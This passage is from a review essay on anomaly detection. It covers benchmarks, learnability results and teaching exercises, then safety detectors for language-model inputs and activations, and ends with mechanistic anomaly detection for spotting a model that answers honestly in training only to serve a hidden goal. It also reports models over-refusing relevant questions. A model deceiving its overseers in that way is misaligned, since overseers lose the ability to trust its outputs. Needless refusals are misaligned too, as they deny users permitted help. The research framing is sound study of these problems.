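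This is why Röchner and colleagues want to test methods on groups of similar applications. They discuss the objection that separate benchmarks would split the field into niches and let researchers choose whichever test their own method wins. They answer that people who work on an application should agree on its tests, and that a group should cover several applications before it gets a benchmark. This approach seems right for someone choosing a detector, but it would take a lot of cooperation.

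Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *MacrOData* that most of ADBench's anomalies are probably global ones that resemble Gaussian noise, which would explain why simple nearest-neighbour methods do so well on the benchmark. They also point out that some of its data sets are near-duplicates and that one has only ten anomalies.

Their replacement has 2,446 data sets in three parts, which correspond roughly to the three ways of building a benchmark:

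- OddBench has 790 tables with real anomalies. To find them, Ding and colleagues searched a collection of 627 million tables from the internet for labels such as "fraud" or "failure", then checked 2,907 candidates by hand.
- OvRBench has 856 tables in which the largest class is normal and the others supply the anomalies.
- SynBench has 800 artificial tables with known types of anomaly.

The results depended on how the researchers built each part. Ding and colleagues rescale scores so that the best method on each data set gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The nearest-neighbour method then averages 0.684 on OddBench and 0.805 on OvRBench. The averages for OutFormer, a newer method, differ less, at 0.739 and 0.821. A benchmark made from held-out classes, like OvRBench, therefore seems to favour classical methods.

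OutFormer is a foundation model for tables. Its developers trained it on many data sets, and given some normal rows, it can score a new table without further training. It came first overall of the 14 methods compared, and paired statistical tests favour it over each of the others. The closest method in average rank is EGMM, a 2013 method that averages the densities from many combinations of Gaussians. On a measure based on precision, OutFormer has an average rank of 4.84 and EGMM 4.88. On the AUC, EGMM is slightly ahead, at 4.76 compared with 4.97, but it is much slower.

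The overall ranking does not show the large reversals on the artificial data. This table gives average ranks, so a method that always came first would score 1. TabPFN-OD, another foundation model, predicts each variable from the others and flags large errors.

| Artificial anomalies | OutFormer | TabPFN-OD | EGMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much spread in some variables | 1.34 | 8.40 | 4.70 |
| Broken relationships between variables | 2.52 | 1.57 | 2.48 |
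| Changes in which variables cause which | 6.76 | 3.10 | 3.40 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that even a simple method does well when its assumptions match the data. TabPFN-OD's assumptions match partly because its earlier training included many kinds of relationship between variables. But a foundation model's assumptions depend on data that the user hasn't seen.

Two choices limit what the comparison can show. Ding and colleagues average each method's results over several settings and try only five random settings for each deep method that needs training. The deep methods' poor results are therefore a fair guide for someone who can't tune them, but a user with labelled anomalies could find better settings. OddBench also leaves out any table on which a classifier trained with labels has an AUC below 60%, which excludes data whose features reveal almost nothing about the anomalies.

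### What normal data cannot teach

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that in general no algorithm can do best on every test if it learns only from normal data. They call detection learnable for a given set of situations if one algorithm, given enough normal data, can get arbitrarily close in every situation to the lowest error possible for the detectors it can choose from.

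If the set includes every possible situation, detection isn't learnable. The earlier example of two Gaussians shows the difficulty. Normal values average 0, anomalies average either 2 or −2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose half of the later observations will be anomalies. Someone who knew that the anomalies averaged 2 would flag everything above 1 and be wrong 15.9% of the time. If the anomalies averaged −2, flagging everything below −1 would give the same error rate.

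The normal data are the same in both situations, so the algorithm can't distinguish between the two situations. The best compromise is to flag values more than 1.34 from zero, which is wrong 21.7% of the time in either situation. More normal data can't lower this error rate, because the missing information is about the anomalies.

In this example, the same value can be normal or anomalous. Fang and colleagues also consider situations in which normal and anomalous values never overlap, and find that detection can still be impossible to learn. For ordinary fully connected neural networks, it is learnable in all such situations only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that helps little in practice, because a greyscale picture with 784 pixels and 256 shades has about 10^1888 possible versions. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*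 (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) extends the theory to measures that researchers commonly report, such as the AUC.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthen one of these results in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They show that a lack of overlap isn't enough even if the algorithm can use any detector and decide how much data to collect. Any finite sample leaves gaps, and a gap may contain either normal observations that haven't turned up yet or anomalies.

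Detection becomes learnable if anomalies are always at least a known distance from normal observations. Suppose a bank somehow knew that every fraud differed by more than €5 from any amount the cardholder might genuinely spend. After genuine payments of €30, €40 and €50, it could accept anything from €25 to €55 and flag the rest without ever missing a fraud. Its false alarms would become rarer as it saw more payments. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that a method of this kind works in general. They also show that detection can be learnable in some cases without a minimum distance, for example if normal data and anomalies don't overlap and the density of normal data changes smoothly enough.

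Fang and colleagues likewise find that detection is learnable under suitable conditions when unfamiliar images clearly differ from the training images, such as handwritten digits for a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. Detection may not be learnable when the unfamiliar images are similar to the training images, such as photographs of other kinds of animal. The researchers conclude that different situations need different algorithms.

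The theorems don't rule out useful detectors. In the Gaussian example, a detector that is wrong 21.7% of the time may be good enough, even if a better one exists. A developer may also need to handle only a few kinds of situation, or may have some labelled anomalies, which the theorems assume are unavailable. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may do well on benchmarks because the data there have convenient properties, such as a clear gap between normal and unfamiliar images. A bank can't tell from genuine payments alone whether its data have such a gap, and the €43 fraud shows that there isn't one in payment amounts.

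## How well do the two reviews serve a course?

If no detector is best everywhere, a course on anomaly detection has to teach students to match a detector's assumptions to a purpose. Neither review is a textbook or has exercises, but teachers can use parts of both.

### What a student needs to know first

A student who knows what an average, a distance and a bell curve are can follow most of the 2009 survey. It covers the types of anomaly and the applications of anomaly detection before it introduces any mathematics.

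The 2021 review defines an anomaly with a formula on its third page. Two pages later it uses Lebesgue measure, the formal version of length, area and volume. The review has 30 numbered equations, and the part on kernels is written for readers who have already encountered infinite-dimensional spaces. A table explains the symbols, but it comes after the conclusion and won't help readers who don't know the ideas behind them.

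The University of Bucharest's anomaly detection course, which runs from October 2026 to January 2027, requires an undergraduate course in numerical methods and lists textbooks on matrix computations and on mathematics for machine learning. A student who had worked through that material should be able to read most of the 2021 review. A biology or business student would do better to start with the 2009 survey.

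### A repeated template and two moons

Chandola and colleagues discuss applications before techniques. For each field, they explain what counts as an anomaly, what the data look like, what makes detection hard and which techniques people have tried. In card fraud, a bank can compare a payment with the same cardholder's past payments or with other payments made in the same place. A €500 payment in a street of jewellers might look odd in the first comparison and ordinary in the second. Students therefore see that the definition of an anomaly depends on the choice of comparison before they learn any algorithms.

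The six families of technique then follow one template, which starts with an assumption and a basic technique. A teacher can assign one family a week, in almost any order, or leave one out. But students may finish with six separate lists of strengths and weaknesses and little idea of how the families are related.

The 2021 review is harder to divide because its later sections use the notation of the earlier ones. A running example called *Big Moon, Small Moon* connects the material. The normal data are 1,000 points scattered around two crescents of different sizes. Ruff and colleagues fit nine models to these points, one for each combination of family and feature map.

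The pictures show the models' weaknesses clearly. A single Gaussian has elliptical contours, so it can't fit two crescents. A kernel density estimate fits them better, but it uses the same width everywhere, which can't suit both a large crescent and a small one. A normalizing flow is the most flexible of the three density models, but it joins the crescents with a bridge where there are no data. A student can learn from this that a neural network has built-in assumptions too.

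However, the example favours the review's definition because its anomalies are spread uniformly over the picture, the case that suits a density threshold best. With only two variables, it also can't show the empty centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian. The ring drawings in the 2009 survey are cruder, but one of them contains a cluster of anomalies on which some of the methods fail, so I would show students both the example and the drawings.

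The review's two practical cases may be its best teaching material, because both the thyroid detector and the wood detector go wrong at first. The thyroid case also makes a good lab session, because the review gives the proportions of the data split, the 11 kernel widths and the rescaling method, so students can repeat it with free software. They should try many random splits, because the test set contains few anomalies.

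<br>

### What has aged

The 2009 survey's assumptions have lasted better than its examples. One description of intrusion detection cites the 183 system calls of SunOS 4.1, an operating system from around 1990. The 2007 version also predates the isolation forest, which now gets a lecture and a lab session in Bucharest. The 2021 review mentions isolation forests only briefly, among the distance-based methods, so it doesn't fill this gap.

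The experiments are the most dated part of the 2021 review, because newer methods have overtaken the nine it tests and foundation models came later. Its code is still useful. Ruff and colleagues used the standard libraries scikit-learn and PyTorch, and link to implementations of Deep SVDD and Deep SAD. They also said they were preparing tutorials and demonstrations for anomaly detection in general.

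Inconsistent names are another problem for students who read more than one text. The one-class support vector machine is a classification method in the 2009 survey, a one-class method in the 2021 review and a "distance based" method in Bucharest. Nearest-neighbour methods are "distance-based" in the 2021 review but "density based" in Bucharest. The same method can often be described in several ways, so none of these labels is wrong, but a teacher should warn students that they vary.

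### What teachers have done with them

The 2009 survey is easy to find in teaching materials. The website for STA551, a statistics course, hosts the 2007 technical report, which has the extra chapter on collective anomalies. The survey's web page has recorded 384,683 hits, but hits measure page loads, not readers or citations.

The slides for CS 5323, a 2017 course on computer security, show how well the survey's template suits a lecture. They reuse the survey's first figure, list of challenges and classification of techniques. For nearest neighbours and clustering, they give the key assumption, then the advantages and drawbacks.

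The slides also present Grubbs's test as a procedure that finds one outlier, removes it and repeats. Students should try this on the seven readings in which 50 and 51 mask each other, where the procedure stops without removing anything.

Assumptions can get lost when teachers condense the material. An April 2026 lecture at Babeș-Bolyai University covers point, contextual and collective anomalies, then says that most methods rely on one idea, that normal points are close to their neighbours and anomalies are far away. In the 2009 survey, only one family of methods makes this assumption. The lecture's example of a collective anomaly is 100 small transfers to the same account within an hour. Those transfers closely resemble one another, so each would have many near neighbours.

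The 2021 review appears in more specialised teaching. A 2023 tutorial at PAKDD, a data mining conference, lists it as one of three key sources and also divides the subject into shallow and deep methods. These examples are too few to show how often teachers use either review, but they are consistent with the difference in difficulty between the two.

### Other texts, and how they define an anomaly

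The tutorial's other two sources are Charu Aggarwal's book *Outlier Analysis* (2017) and a 2021 review by Guansong Pang and colleagues, *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection*. Aggarwal's book is also the main reference for the Bucharest course. Seven chapters cover the basic algorithms, five cover particular kinds of data, including sequences and networks, and one covers applications. The book has exercises and a solution manual, which the reviews lack, and it covers related observations more fully than they do.

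Aggarwal's first chapter, *An Introduction to Outlier Analysis*, uses "outlier" for a data point that could be an abnormality or noise, and "anomaly" for an outlier that interests an analyst. This is close to how the SNAD astronomers use the two words. The distinction helps students see why a high score doesn't finish the analysis, but it doesn't tell them what should interest the analyst.

Pang and colleagues define anomalies as observations that differ significantly from the majority. This definition is easy to remember, but under it the legitimate connections could count as anomalies during the worm outbreak.

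Rob Hyndman's *That's Weird* (2026) teaches anomaly detection in R. The accompanying package, *weird* (Hyndman, 2026), contains all the functions and data for the book's examples, and its latest version came out on 20 November. A related paper, *Anomaly detection using surprisals* (Hyndman and Frazier, 2026), defines an anomaly as an observation with unusually low probability under a specified model, which may be wrong. This definition would suit a class well.

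The 2021 review by Ruff and colleagues defines anomalies by the true law of normality, so if two students use different models and disagree about whether a point is an anomaly, at least one is wrong. Under Hyndman and Frazier's definition, both can be right about their own models, and they have to say which model they mean.

Hyndman and Frazier also make the threshold less dependent on the model. They calculate each observation's surprisal, the same negative logarithm that the bank used as its anomaly score. They can estimate how unusual an observation is by the share of observations with a surprisal at least as high. This share depends only on the ranking, so two models that rank the observations in the same order give the same answer. As a rough guide, they want at least ten observations beyond the threshold, which means 1,000 observations for an α of 1%. With fewer, they fit a curve to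 the highest surprisals.

Some teachers tell students that there is no general definition of an anomaly. In slides for a course at Graz University of Technology, Maximilian Toller divides odd data into unlikely, discordant and contaminated, then admits that it is hard to tell which is which, that there is "no universal decision criterion" and that the judgement is "ultimately subjective". Toller suggests using knowledge of the field the data come from. That is sound advice, but "subjective" could make students think that any answer will do, when some answers are clearly better than others once someone has stated a purpose.

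Students who go on to machine learning will also meet out-of-distribution detection, which the 2021 review treats as the same problem as anomaly detection. Ruff and colleagues reason that if two distributions can both produce an input, nobody can tell for certain which one did, so a detector can only check whether the input lies outside the dense regions of the normal data. Li and colleagues would reply that one distribution can still be the more likely source. Reading the two arguments together would make a good seminar.

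### A class exercise

The following exercise takes about an hour and needs only a calculator. It uses 15 invented eruption times for a geyser, in seconds:

1, 110, 115, 118, 175, 226, 230, 233, 235, 238, 240, 242, 245, 248, 252

The teacher divides the class into three groups and gives each a purpose. The first group runs the geyser's archive and wants to find recording errors. The second studies how geysers work and wants to find eruptions of an unusual kind. The third guides tourists and wants to find eruptions that would disappoint them, meaning those under two minutes. Each group labels the data before anyone runs a detector and cannot change its labels afterwards.

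The archivists should label only the 1, since an eruption is very unlikely to last one second. The scientists should label the 175, which falls between the short and long eruptions. The guides should label the 110, 115 and 118, but they may argue about the 1, because they can't tell from a recording error what the tourists saw.

Everyone then runs two detectors. The first measures each value's distance from the median, 233. It multiplies the median of those distances, 12, by 1.483 to get 17.8, then divides each distance by 17.8 and flags scores above 3.5. The second detector measures each value's distance to its second-nearest neighbour and flags any distance above 20 seconds.

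| Eruption (seconds) | Who labels it an anomaly | Median score | Distance to second neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Archivists | 13.0, flagged | 114, flagged |
| 110, 115, 118 | Guides | 6.5 to 6.9, flagged | 5 to 8, passes |
| 175 | Scientists | 3.3, passes | 55, flagged |
| 226 to 252 | Nobody | At most 1.1, passes | At most 7, passes |

The median detector catches everything the guides want but misses the scientists' only anomaly. The neighbour detector does the opposite. Both find the archivists' error, but the median detector also gives them three false alarms and the neighbour detector one.

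Students then have to trace each disagreement to an assumption. The median detector assumes that normal eruptions lie around a single centre, so it flags the short ones. Lowering its threshold wouldn't solve the scientists' problem, because the 175 is closer to the median than the short eruptions are, and any threshold that flagged the 175 would flag them too. The neighbour detector assumes that anything with two close neighbours is normal, and each short eruption has exactly two.

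They can check the second explanation by using the third-nearest neighbour instead. The short eruptions then score between 57 and 65, so the detector flags them too. A group that answered "the neighbour method is more accurate" would have to reconsider.

Hyndman and Frazier recommend a similar check, which is to rank the observations under two plausible models and see whether the same ones come out on top. Here both detectors rank the 1 first, but the median detector ranks the 110 second and the neighbour detector ranks the 175 second, so the ranking depends on the model. Hyndman and Frazier also set a threshold by counting, but this data set is too small for that. Even the most surprising of 15 observations has a share of 1/15, or 6.7%, so with an α of 5% the method could never flag anything.

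A class with computers can go on to analyze data on real eruptions of Old Faithful, a geyser in Yellowstone National Park, which come with the R package. Hyndman reports that classical outlier tests flag only one eruption, recorded as lasting one second, which is almost certainly a recording error. Those tests would be enough for the archivists, but the scientists and the guides would need other methods.

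## What counts as an unusual input to an advanced AI system?

Each group in the geyser exercise has one purpose, but people use a general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, for many purposes, such as getting recipes, legal advice, poems and computer code. Developers still want to notice strange inputs, because the model may answer them badly or the user may intend harm. To apply Ruff and colleagues' definition, a developer must first choose a law of normality, P+, and several choices are reasonable.

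### Four versions of normal

The developer could start with the text the model learned from, as the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) does. This works for a narrow model, such as the one in *AP-OOD* (2026) that learned to summarise news articles and then receives a cooking recipe. But a general-purpose model learns from a large part of the internet, where recipes are as ordinary as news.

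Recent user traffic is closer to what the developer cares about, but it changes over time, and any misuse that is already common counts as normal.

The developer could also define normal inputs by the model's intended uses, which means deciding what people should ask rather than estimating what they do ask. A company that builds a single application on top of the model can use a narrower definition and accept only inputs that belong to its task.

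Suppose the application is a cooking assistant, and consider four inputs:

- a question about baking bread, written in Faroese, which has fewer than 100,000 speakers
- garbled text from a badly scanned document
- a school chemistry question about balancing an equation
- "How can I hide the taste of nuts in a sauce?", from someone who plans to serve the sauce to a guest with a nut allergy

The verdicts in the table are plausible, assuming that the developer removed garbled pages from the training text and that users often paste in bad scans.

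| Input | Training text | Recent traffic | Intended uses | Cooking task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread question in Faroese | Flagged | Flagged | Passes | Passes |
| Garbled text | Flagged | Passes | Passes | Flagged |
| Chemistry question | Passes | Passes | Passes | Flagged |
| Sauce question | Passes | Passes | Flagged, if the aim is known | Passes |

No two columns match. Each of the three harmless inputs is flagged by at least one definition, while three of the four definitions pass the harmful one. Even the definition based on intended uses flags the sauce question only if someone knows the asker's aim. The wording doesn't reveal that aim, because a cook who prefers a milder sauce could ask the same question.

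Being unusual and being harmful are therefore separate properties. A detector of unusual inputs is useful against harm only to the extent that the two properties coincide, which depends on the application and on the choice of P+.

### Scoring text by its probability

A language model writes by estimating the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It can also estimate the probability of each token in a text someone else wrote, and multiply these probabilities to get the probability of the whole text.

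Longer texts have lower probabilities, so researchers usually report perplexity, which adjusts for length. Suppose the four tokens of a phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. If four garbled tokens each have a probability of 0.001, their perplexity is 1,000, as if the model were choosing among 1,000 equally likely tokens each time. The logarithm of the perplexity is the bank's anomaly score averaged over the tokens.

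A threshold on perplexity should catch the garbled text. It would probably flag the Faroese question too, if the model had learned little Faroese, and it would pass the sauce question, which is fluent English. It could also miss repetitive text, just as the bank's joint density misses 100 identical payments. One word repeated hundreds of times can have a very low perplexity, because each repetition makes the next easier to predict.

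Another method compares an input's probability under a general model with its probability under a copy trained further on the application's own text, which in this example is about cooking. Suppose a question about bread has a probability of 10^−30 under the cooking model and 10^−36 under the general one, while a chemistry question has 10^−40 and 10^−33. The bread question is a million times more likely under the cooking model than under the general one, and the chemistry question is ten million times less likely. This is the likelihood ratio again, with general text standing in for the anomaly distribution. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, object that such methods take a lot of computation and assume that the general model covers every anomaly.

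### Measuring distance between representations

When a language model processes a text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar activations. A detector can record the activations for many normal texts, then measure how far a new text's activations are from them, using a Gaussian, a sphere or nearest neighbours as before. The numbers can also come from an embedding model, a smaller model that only turns text into numbers.

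*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant for railway engineers that uses a simple version. The assistant finds the passages in its document collection that seem most relevant to a question and rejects the question if their average similarity to it is below 0.3, where 1 is the maximum. Here P+ is whatever resembles the documents. But the average can be low even when one passage is a good match. If four passages have similarities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.275 and the assistant rejects the question, although the first passage may well answer it.

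Ganguly and colleagues tried to detect harmful text in general this way. They collected about 40,000 harmless prompts and ran them through three embedding models. For each new prompt, their detector calculates four quantities per embedding model, such as how many harmless prompts have the new one in their neighbourhood. It then fits a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine to the 12 numbers. Two of the four quantities also depend on the other prompts in the same test batch, so the same prompt can get different scores in different batches.

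The table compares the AUC of the Gaussian version with that of DuoGuard, a model that learned from labelled harmful text.

| Source of harmful texts | Ganguly and colleagues | DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 98.9% | 82.7% |
| Davidson (hate speech and offensive posts) | 98.7% | 89.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 96.8% | 82.4% |
| BeaverTails (requests for harmful content) | 72.8% | 85.3% |

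The high figures are less impressive than they look because the harmless and harmful texts came from different collections. The harmless texts were mostly instructions and questions for a chatbot, while OffensEval consists of social media posts. A detector that flagged every social media post, even the friendly ones, would do very well on that test. Ganguly and colleagues also report consistent results in more than 14 languages, but their harmless examples were in English, so a detector could do well by flagging everything in another language. A fairer test would have included harmless social media posts and harmless text in other languages, such as Hindi.

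Two further tests by Ganguly and colleagues support this reading. When the normal texts were mathematics problems and the anomalies were about subjects such as philosophy or cooking, nearly every method had an almost perfect AUC. When the normal texts were replies people had preferred in a set of conversations and the anomalies were the replies they had rejected, every method had an AUC close to 50%. The preferred replies already contained a lot of profanity, and the two kinds of reply were often nearly identical. The AUC therefore seems to reflect how much two collections of text differ, whatever the reason.

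### Activations from six language models

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with activations from six language models. They fitted each detector to most of a set of about 206,000 safe examples per model, then tested it on the remaining safe examples and about 314,000 unsafe ones. The unsafe examples included requests for harmful content, hateful language and attacks designed to make a model misbehave.

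Their own detectors first pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder. This network re-expresses a few thousand numbers as 16,384 features, of which only about 100 are active for a typical text. The simpler detector, FreqMask-KM, sorts the safe examples into clusters, keeps only the most frequently active features, and measures the distance from a new example to the nearest cluster centre. The other detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, adjusts the autoencoder for each cluster and uses the reconstruction error as the score.

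Chen and colleagues compared these with older methods and with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on both safe and unsafe examples. The table gives results for two of the six models. "Caught" is the share of unsafe examples that a method flags when its false alarm rate is 5%.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: AUC | Caught | Gemma 4 26B: AUC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, with labels | 97.2% | 90.5% | 98.3% | 94.2% |
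| FreqMask-KM | 93.7% | 45.7% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 91.2% | 45.0% | 90.4% | 64.2% |
| Single Gaussian | 91.3% | 40.9% | 90.1% | 64.1% |
| One-class support vector machine | 84.1% | 18.5% | 88.6% | 51.2% |
| Deep SVDD | 47.5% | 3.6% | 66.5% | 11.6% |

Detection without unsafe examples works to some extent, but the new methods add little to the oldest one. Across the five larger models, a single Gaussian averages an AUC of 89.3%, compared with 90.4% and 90.9% for the two new detectors. Deep SVDD does worse than guessing on Llama 3. Chen and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its AUC, which requires labelled unsafe examples, as in the thyroid case.

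The bigger problem appeared when the test also included sentence-completion questions and ordinary requests for help, two kinds of harmless text missing from the safe examples. With the threshold still set for 5% false alarms on familiar text, FreqMask-KM flagged between 12% and 92% of this unfamiliar harmless text, depending on the language model. Its AUC on the enlarged test was below 50% for three of the six models, meaning it tended to rate harmful examples as more normal than harmless ones.

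Chen and colleagues corrected this by rescaling the scores separately in each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe examples (about 3,100 texts) and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones (about 540). The AUC of the two new detectors rose to at least 96% on every model, and neither flagged more than 4.1% of the unfamiliar harmless text. But the corrected detector has learned from examples of both the harms it is meant to find and the harmless texts that had confused it. A third kind of unfamiliar harmless text could cause the same problem.

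The correction works because the unsafe examples were concentrated, with two to nine clusters containing half of them on each model. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Its detector learns from only 200 safe prompts. It finds the main direction of their activations, measures the angle between each new prompt's activations and that direction, and flags prompts whose angles are unusually large or small. The AUC was at least 93.7% on all six model variants tested. The angles of harmful prompts had a standard deviation of about 0.03 radians, compared with 0.27 for safe ones.

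Many detectors assume that anomalies are spread uniformly, and a tight group of anomalies violates that assumption. This doesn't matter if the detector learns only from safe prompts, because the group can still lie far from them. But a developer who fitted a detector to unlabelled user traffic could have the problem shown in the 2009 survey's third drawing, where a dense group of anomalies looks like one more kind of normal behaviour.

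### Describing what is normal in words

A developer can also write down what is normal and ask a language model to check each input against that description. *LPG* (2026) contrasts guard models with a fixed list of harm categories with newer ones that read a policy when they run and so don't need retraining when the policy changes.

One policy in *PL-Guard* (2026) has only three sentences, which in effect require answering safe requests, refusing requests for harmful instructions, and not refusing harmless requests just because they mention a dangerous topic. The last rule is hard to apply using distances, because a historian's question about poisonings at a royal court may be close to a poisoner's question in vocabulary and subject.

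*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can keep to one application's task. The researchers wrote policies for 21 specialised assistants and ran each assistant on 20 openly available models, with no separate guard. Each assistant received 50 questions within its task and 3,351 factual questions on unrelated school and university subjects, all in English, Chinese and Hindi. The unrelated questions were harmless but out of place, like the chemistry question in the cooking example.

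In English, the largest Qwen-3 model accepted 99.1% of the relevant questions and refused 99.3% of the unrelated ones. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 99.6% of the relevant questions but refused only 69.7% of the unrelated ones, which its policy ruled out. Mistral 24B refused 99.9% of the unrelated questions but accepted only 73.1% of the relevant ones, and only 49.0% in Hindi, a language with hundreds of millions of speakers. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

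Strict checks also often reject valid questions that contain an out-of-scope term, according to *Carolina Guide* (2026), which describes a university policy assistant. When a question is rejected, the assistant suggests related ones that it can answer.

Longer policies are harder to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies with about 20 rules each. A model has to name exactly the rules that a conversation breaks. At the easiest level, it can judge each rule separately. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest rewrites the policy using invented concepts that the model can't know from training. Of the ten leading general-purpose models and five guard models tested, GPT-5.5 did best. It was exactly right in 54.0% of cases at the easiest level, 35.3% at the next and 12.9% at the hardest.

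These figures make the models look worse than they are for most practical purposes. If a model judged each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 20 right in 54% of cases. A developer who only wants to know whether a conversation breaks any rule has an easier task. Still, the fall from 54.0% to 12.9% suggests that models apply a familiar idea of harm much more reliably than a new definition of normal. A written P+ often requires them to apply a new definition.

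A model that applies a written policy works as an anomaly detector if the policy lists what is allowed and rejects everything else. If the policy lists what is forbidden instead, the model classifies known harms, using descriptions rather than examples.

### When known harms are a better guide

A classifier that learns from examples of harm does much better when future harms resemble those examples. On the five larger models that Chen and colleagues tested, the linear probe caught between 91% and 96% of unsafe examples at a 5% false alarm rate, while each model's best method without labels caught between 46% and 73%. We would expect this gap from the formula for the odds, because labels provide information about the density of anomalies that safe examples can't.

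Ruff and colleagues point out that if the labelled anomalies represent future ones, the task is ordinary classification and hardly counts as anomaly detection. A service that only removes hate speech in one language may come close to this, because it has a fairly stable idea of what to look for and can collect thousands of examples.

The condition fails for new methods of attack, harms that nobody thought to label, and subjects new to the model. Chen and colleagues give all three as reasons for learning from safe text instead. They treat the probe's performance as an upper bound because it had labels for harms like those in the test, so its results don't show how well it would detect a new kind of harm.

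As with card fraud, most alarms are false if harm is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, then based on the Llama 3 figures, one alarm in 110 from FreqMask-KM would be real, and one in 56 from the probe. A flag is then a reason to look more closely rather than to block a user.

Chen and colleagues advise against replacing supervised safety systems with detectors like theirs. They warn that an operator who gets too many false alarms may loosen the threshold and so miss more harm. Ganguly and colleagues suggest using a lightweight detector for clear outliers and a model that can reason about context for borderline cases. That seems sensible, but neither would catch the sauce question, because the cook's intention isn't in the text.

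### Rejection, unknown classes and adversarial examples

Near the end of their review, Ruff and colleagues relate anomaly detection to several ways of making classifiers safer. One is a reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer when no class has a high probability, for example when it gives a picture a 52% chance of being a cat and a 48% chance of being a dog. This deals with pictures near the boundary between known classes, which may be ordinary.

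Open set recognition deals with inputs from classes that were missing from training, such as a rabbit shown to the same classifier. Ruff and colleagues treat the rabbit as a draw from the anomaly distribution, so the detectors in their review apply to it. In both problems, the training data also have class labels, which show how P+ divides into parts.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. For example, a person looking at an altered picture of a dog still sees a dog, but the classifier labels it "cat". Ruff and colleagues observe that the picture probably should count as normal, since it shows a dog. The anomaly is the combination of that picture with the label "cat".

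Some of this carries over to open-ended text. *AP-OOD* notes that many existing detectors assume a short list of classes, which a language model does not have. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, address this by treating each choice of the next token as a classification. They use the idea to detect made-up statements in a model's answers, rather than unusual questions. Uncertainty about the next token is an imperfect guide to unusual inputs because it can also be high for ordinary ones. For example, hundreds of continuations are reasonable after "For dinner tonight I might cook", so a good model should be uncertain.

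Open set recognition suits an application like the railway assistant, which has a fixed list of topics. It is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no such list for identifying new topics.

The idea of an anomalous combination carries over best. Chen and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the model's own reply, so their detectors respond to the request and the reply together. Their safe examples include attacks that the model correctly refused, so the same request can be part of a normal conversation if the model refuses it and an anomalous one if the model complies. This fits what most developers want, since a harmful request does little damage if the model refuses it. But it means the detector can't classify the conversation until the model has responded.

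## Can unusual behaviour by an AI system be flagged without a list of bad behaviours?

A detector that receives the model's reply as well as the request has more information, but the developer still has to decide which replies are bad. The developer could list them, but nobody can foresee every way a new system might fail. Anomaly detection seems to avoid this problem because it needs only examples of good behaviour. However, good and bad behaviour can look the same from the outside, so some researchers want to compare what happens inside the model instead.

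### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano set out this idea, called mechanistic anomaly detection, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding information that is represented inside a model but missing from its output.

In Christiano's example, a diamond lies in a vault with several cameras, and an AI model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. If the model predicts that the diamond will stay in view, the diamond may actually stay there, or a thief may replace it with a fake or tamper with the cameras. The predicted pictures are the same in each case, so a detector that uses only the pictures can't distinguish between them.

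The proposed method starts with trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera and is really there. Researchers work out how the model's internal calculations lead it to predict that the diamond will appear on camera. For each new case, they check whether the same explanation applies, and flag the case if it doesn't. They don't need a list of the tricks a thief might use.

This is different from looking for unusual prompts. Christiano points out that a model may process an ordinary input in an abnormal way, or a strange input in the normal way. The question in Faroese, for example, could go unflagged if the model answered it in the same way as other questions about bread.

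Christiano hopes the method could also catch a model that answers honestly during training only because honesty serves some other goal, and later gives false answers. Both kinds of answer might involve the same parts of the model but come from different reasoning.

### What counts as the same reason?

The method tests whether the model produced an output in a different way, rather than whether the output itself is anomalous. This requires a definition of "different", because a model's internal activity is never exactly the same for two different inputs. Christiano wants to compare explanations rather than raw activity, but admits that no adequate definition of an explanation exists yet.

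Christiano suggests a rule for the simplest case, in which each prediction has one of several separate reasons. Researchers choose a small share, ε (epsilon), that is larger than the share of trusted cases in which something bad might have happened unnoticed. They then flag a new case if the reason for its prediction accounts for at most ε of the trusted cases.

Suppose ε is 1%. In 97% of the trusted cases the diamond was safe because nobody tried to steal it, and in the other 3% because a lock stopped the thief. Both reasons pass, while camera tampering, which never occurred, gets flagged. But the researchers could divide the quiet nights into 200 equally common kinds by lighting and temperature. Each kind would account for about 0.5% of the cases, so the rule would flag every quiet night. The bank had the same problem when it gave each foreign country a separate code. The rule is a threshold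 on rarity, like the one in the 2021 review, but it applies to reasons instead of observations. Its result depends on how finely someone divides those reasons.

A more serious problem is that the rule also flags good behaviour when it is new. Suppose the model designs a trap that catches the thief. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that appears in none of the trusted cases, so the rule flags the trap as well as the tampering. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the post thought that in the typical important case, people want things done for unusual reasons. Filan (2023), who interviewed Christiano's collaborator Mark Xu, also describes how to relate these anomalies to bad behaviour as a core problem.

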